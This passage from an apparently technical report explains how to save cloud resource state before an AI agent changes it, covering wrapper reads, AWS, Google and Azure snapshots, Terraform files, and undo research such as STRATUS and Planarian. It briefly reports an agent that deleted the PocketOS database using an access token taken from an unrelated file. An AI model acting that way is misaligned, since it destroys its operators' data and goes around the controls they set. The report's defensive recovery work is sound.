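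A bucket in a separate AWS account is a good place for the copies. The wrapper needs permission to add files there but not to delete them, and versioning should be on so that a second file with the same name doesn't erase the first.

### What a fresh copy adds

The wrapper can save any resource type that the provider lets it read, including types that the history services don't support. AWS Config doesn't record Lambda event source mappings, which pass messages from a queue to a function. Suppose an agent changes how many messages a mapping passes at a time from 100 to 1. With the mapping's ID in `$ID`, the wrapper would run:

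```
aws lambda get-event-source-mapping --uuid $ID > before.json
aws s3 cp before.json s3://agent-undo/20261005-140312-before.json
aws lambda update-event-source-mapping --uuid $ID --batch-size 1
aws lambda get-event-source-mapping --uuid $ID > after.json
```

The old batch size is in `before.json`. The last command may read the mapping too early, because AWS applies the update in the background and the mapping's state is "Updating" until it finishes. The wrapper should repeat the read until the state is no longer "Updating", then save the result beside `before.json`.

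Saving the state just before the agent acts almost eliminates staleness. If one second passes between the read and the write, and people change the resource once a day on average, the staleness formula gives a risk of about 0.001%, compared with 37% for daily recording. The wrapper also copies the state before every change, so it keeps intermediate states that AWS Config can lose when changes come in quick succession.

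A wrapper can also save some contents, such as a Lambda function's code. AWS Config keeps only a hash of that code, but the `get-function` call returns a temporary link for downloading the code. The wrapper can use it to save the old code before the agent uploads a new version.

### What a wrapper misses

Ordinary read calls leave out secrets such as passwords. The wrapper could save them by using the separate call that reveals secrets, but then anyone who could read its store could use the passwords. It may be safer to forbid the agent to change a database password.

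A request can also affect resources that it doesn't name. Deleting a virtual machine on AWS may also delete its attached disks, depending on a setting for each disk. A wrapper that saved only the machine's settings would have no copy of the disks' settings. Deployments are harder still, because a request to update a CloudFormation stack names the stack but can change dozens of resources. The wrapper would have to create a change set first and read every resource listed in it.

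The wrapper saves nothing if the agent bypasses it. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database used an access token from an unrelated file, and a wrapper around its normal tools wouldn't have intercepted the call. The company therefore has to keep other credentials away from the agent and check the audit log for changes that have no saved copy.

Another person or process can still change the resource between the read and the write. Suppose the wrapper reads the firewall group, a colleague adds port 8443 half a second later, and the agent then removes port 5432. On its second read, the wrapper can flag the new rule because the agent didn't request it. The same timing is more dangerous with a bucket policy, because the agent's request replaces the whole policy and erases the colleague's edit. Neither copy contains that edit, so the operator would have to find it in the audit log.

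A lock can stop two agents from interfering with each other if both use the wrapper, but it doesn't stop a colleague from making changes in the provider's console. Conditional requests can detect those changes, where the provider offers them. If the wrapper sends a Google access policy with the `etag` from its earlier read, Google rejects the request if someone has edited the policy since.

### A snapshot of the account before the session

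A company can also copy the settings of the whole account before an agent starts. This needs no wrapper and covers resources that nobody expected the agent to touch. On AWS, the command in AWS's *Delivering Configuration Snapshots to an Amazon S3 Bucket* is:

```
aws configservice deliver-config-snapshot --delivery-channel-name default
```

It matters whether this command makes AWS Config read the resources again or only copies the items it has already recorded, and AWS's descriptions are ambiguous. AWS's *Understanding the differences between configuration history and configuration snapshot files* describes the result as "a point-in-time capture of the configurations of all the resources", which sounds like a fresh read. But it also explains that history files and snapshots contain the same configuration items, delivered to two different folders.

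Other evidence suggests that a snapshot copies existing configuration items rather than reading the resources again. AWS (2025) defines a snapshot as a collection of configuration items, which AWS Config creates when it detects a change or at the chosen recording frequency. According to AWS's *DeliverConfigSnapshot*, the call schedules a delivery and fails if no recorder is running. In a sample snapshot from AWS, a disk's item has its own capture time. None of this rules out a fresh read, but an operator should assume that the snapshot doesn't trigger one.

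If AWS Config doesn't read resources again when it creates a snapshot, a snapshot taken a minute before the agent's session can contain day-old settings for any resource type recorded daily. A company can test this by setting one resource type to daily recording, changing a test resource of that type and immediately requesting a snapshot. If the snapshot contains the old setting, AWS Config didn't read the resource again.

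The snapshot includes only the current region and the resource types that the recorder tracks. The command returns an ID before the file is ready, so a script should wait for AWS's completion message before it lets the agent start.

Google's export is less urgent because an operator can request it after an agent does damage. Exporting before the session is still useful if the company wants to keep the settings for more than 35 days, though the export has the same delays as the rest of Google's inventory.

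Azure customers gain the most from a copy made in advance, because Azure's change records contain no settings for deleted resources. Resource Graph has a table of current resources, which this query reads for one resource group:

```
resources
| where resourceGroup == "shop-prod"
| project id, type, location, tags, sku, identity, properties
```

Role assignments are in a separate table, `authorizationresources`, which the operator also needs to query. Results come in pages, so the script has to keep fetching pages until it has saved the last one.

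Any of these copies can become outdated during the session. If an agent starts work at 9:00 and changes a resource at 16:00, a colleague has had seven hours to change it first.

#### Restoring only what the agent touched

An account snapshot is useful for looking up old values, but it shouldn't be restored as a whole. *EvoUndo* (2026) tests this on an agent's *harness*, the software that connects a language model to its tools. In each of 300 tasks, one change altered the harness, a legitimate change followed, and the undo had to reverse the first while preserving the second.

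Restoring the full snapshot failed in all 300 tasks because it erased the later change. Saving and restoring only the values the first change had modified succeeded in all 300 when the later change affected a different part of the harness, but in 159 when both changes affected the same part. The same problem arises when an agent and a colleague edit the same firewall group, and the three-way comparison is meant to solve it.

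In *EvoUndo*'s own method, a language model writes a recovery program. This method solved no tasks beyond those solved with the saved values, and it failed 57 of those in one comparison and 28 in the other. The experiment didn't involve cloud resources, but its results favour small saved copies over repairs that a model has to work out.

### Infrastructure files as a before-state

Companies that use Terraform or CloudFormation already have files that describe many of their resources. These files can include resource types that AWS Config doesn't support, such as DNS records, and version control keeps old versions for as long as the company wants. The files are also convenient for rebuilding something an agent deleted, because a tool can apply them.

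But they describe what the company last decided to deploy, which may differ from what was running. Three situations give the wrong before-state:

- Someone changed the resource by hand, for example by enlarging a machine during an outage. The file still has the old size.
- Someone edited the file but hasn't deployed it. The operator needs the version from the last successful deployment, which may not be the newest.
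- The setting is a variable whose value comes from somewhere else, such as the deployment pipeline. The operator needs the value from that deployment too.

Files don't help with resources that people created by hand, or with settings that the provider filled in by default.

Terraform's state file has more detail because it stores the values the provider returned, including many defaults. But it is only as recent as the last time Terraform updated it. If an agent makes its change through Terraform, the current state file contains the agent's settings, and the operator needs an earlier version, which a bucket with versioning can keep.

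The state file can also be missing or out of date, as it was in the DataTalks.Club case. Since then, alexeyondata has moved the file from a single computer to a storage bucket.

State files may contain passwords in plain text, so they can supply hidden values that neither AWS Config nor an ordinary read would return. For the same reason, only agents that need a state file should be able to read it.

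These sources work best together:

| | Read before each write | Snapshot before the session | Infrastructure files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the copy | seconds | up to the length of the session, plus recording delays | since the last deployment |
| Types covered | any that the wrapper can read | those that the service supports | those that the company described |
| Side effects on other resources | usually missed | covered for supported types | covered for described resources |
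| Changes made around the wrapper | missed | covered for supported types | covered for described resources |

If the saved copies of a resource differ, the wrapper's copy is normally the right one because it is the newest. The other copies are fallbacks for resources the wrapper didn't save.

### Experiments on agents with undo

Some researchers have given agents a way to undo their own changes. The most relevant experiment is *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), in which a group of agents repairs faults in cloud services and reverses its own failed repairs.

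STRATUS has four agents. One detects a fault, one diagnoses it, one tries to repair it, and one undoes the repair if it fails. Only the last two can change anything, and a lock prevents them from doing so at the same time. A repair attempt can contain at most 20 commands.

Before each attempt, the system calculates a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

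The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers. After the attempt, STRATUS recalculates the score. If the score has risen or the system has crashed, the undo agent reverses the changes. Otherwise, the changes stay. In one of the paper's examples, a repair with a faulty software image raises the score from 15 to 30, and the undo returns it to 15.

STRATUS keeps a stack of its commands, each with the recorded state of the resource it changed, and undoes them by restoring those states, starting with the newest. In one example, it deletes a pod (a group of containers that run together) and then changes the settings of one service twice, 21 seconds apart, with a separate stack entry for each change.

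This approach suits Kubernetes, which STRATUS manages, because users submit the settings they want and Kubernetes works to match them. An old description can therefore be resubmitted as a new request. Records from AWS, Google Cloud and Azure must usually be converted before they can be used this way.

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on emulated cloud services, not on a company's live system. One benchmark, AIOpsLab, has 13 repair problems. With the model GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine, while the benchmark's own agent solved six. To measure what undo contributed, the researchers removed it and then removed retries as well:

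| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Retries with undo | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying without undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt, because each retry began in whatever state the last attempt had left. Adding undo solved six more. That is a large gain, but it was measured on 13 problems with one model. The full system solved only three problems with each of the weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3.

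On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems with GPT-4o, while the benchmark's own agent had a 9.2% success rate. This result is less convincing because, in eight ITBench problems, STRATUS benefited from artificial faults that didn't return after a restart. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not fix a real fault, such as a wrong setting.

The experiment measured how often the system repaired a fault. It did not measure how accurately the system restored old settings. The paper's guarantee that STRATUS never leaves a system worse off assumes that every undo is exact and that no other agent is making changes. The researchers say perfect undo remains difficult in practice. To reduce the risk, STRATUS rejects or replaces actions it can't reverse. For example, when an agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves it to a backup volume instead.

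The severity score would also not reflect some of the damage in the invented session. Closing port 5432 would probably raise alerts because the database connections would fail, but overwriting the bucket policy might not raise any until an editor tried to upload a file. Without an alert, the score would stay the same and STRATUS would keep the change. An operator would need the saved policy to reverse it days later.

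#### Undo through a proxy

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, put a proxy between an agent and a remote service, much like the wrapper. Their prototype works with a PostgreSQL database. For each change, the proxy runs three steps as a single database transaction:

1. Copy the rows that the agent's statement will affect.
2. Run the agent's statement.
3. Record the keys of the rows it changed or added.

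To undo the changes, the proxy works backwards through its log, restoring the saved values and deleting added rows. It rejects any request that it can't make reversible.

The copy and the change belong to one transaction, so the database can prevent another writer from changing the data between them. The cloud calls in the invented session lack this protection because the read and the write are separate requests. Planarian also saves the rows themselves, which a configuration history can't do. But it assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent uses, an assumption that would often be false in a shared production database.

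The researchers replayed recorded agent sessions for 50 database tasks on one server. Saving a restore point after every request and rolling back added 3% to the total time. This result comes from a test database and doesn't show how often an undo would succeed on a live cloud. The paper's largest reported gain, a score 15 times as high, comes from an agent that used restore points to replay parts of a Mario game.

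#### Inverse operations for cloud calls

Other designs define an inverse for each action. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a sandbox that restores files after a failed step, with a performance overhead of 14.5%. According to the paper, extending the sandbox to the cloud would require defining the inverse of every call it permits. For instance, if an agent starts a virtual machine and a later check fails, the sandbox would have to terminate the machine.

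An agent can undo the creation of a machine with just the machine's ID, but to undo a resize it also needs a saved record of the old size. SagaLLM, another 2025 system, has a language model prepare the reversing actions when it plans a workflow, according to *POLAR* (2026). If a colleague changes a setting after the plan records its value, the reversal will restore the wrong value.

The planner-based AWS prototype by Weber and colleagues could have reversed only one of the session's four changes, the resize. A list of its supported operations from NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre behind the prototype, does not include individual firewall rules, bucket policies or DNS records.

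Undo is still rare in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep memory and other state, found some form of rollback in 27, or about 6%. These include systems that only revert an agent's own memory, and undo for outside effects such as deletions was rarer. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) lists STRATUS's approach among practices whose evidence comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

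A company that builds a wrapper therefore has to test the wrapper's accuracy itself. In a test account, the company can have an agent make each kind of change the agent will be allowed to make, have someone edit some of the same resources, and then run the undo. Comparing every setting with the intended result would reveal errors that a severity score misses.
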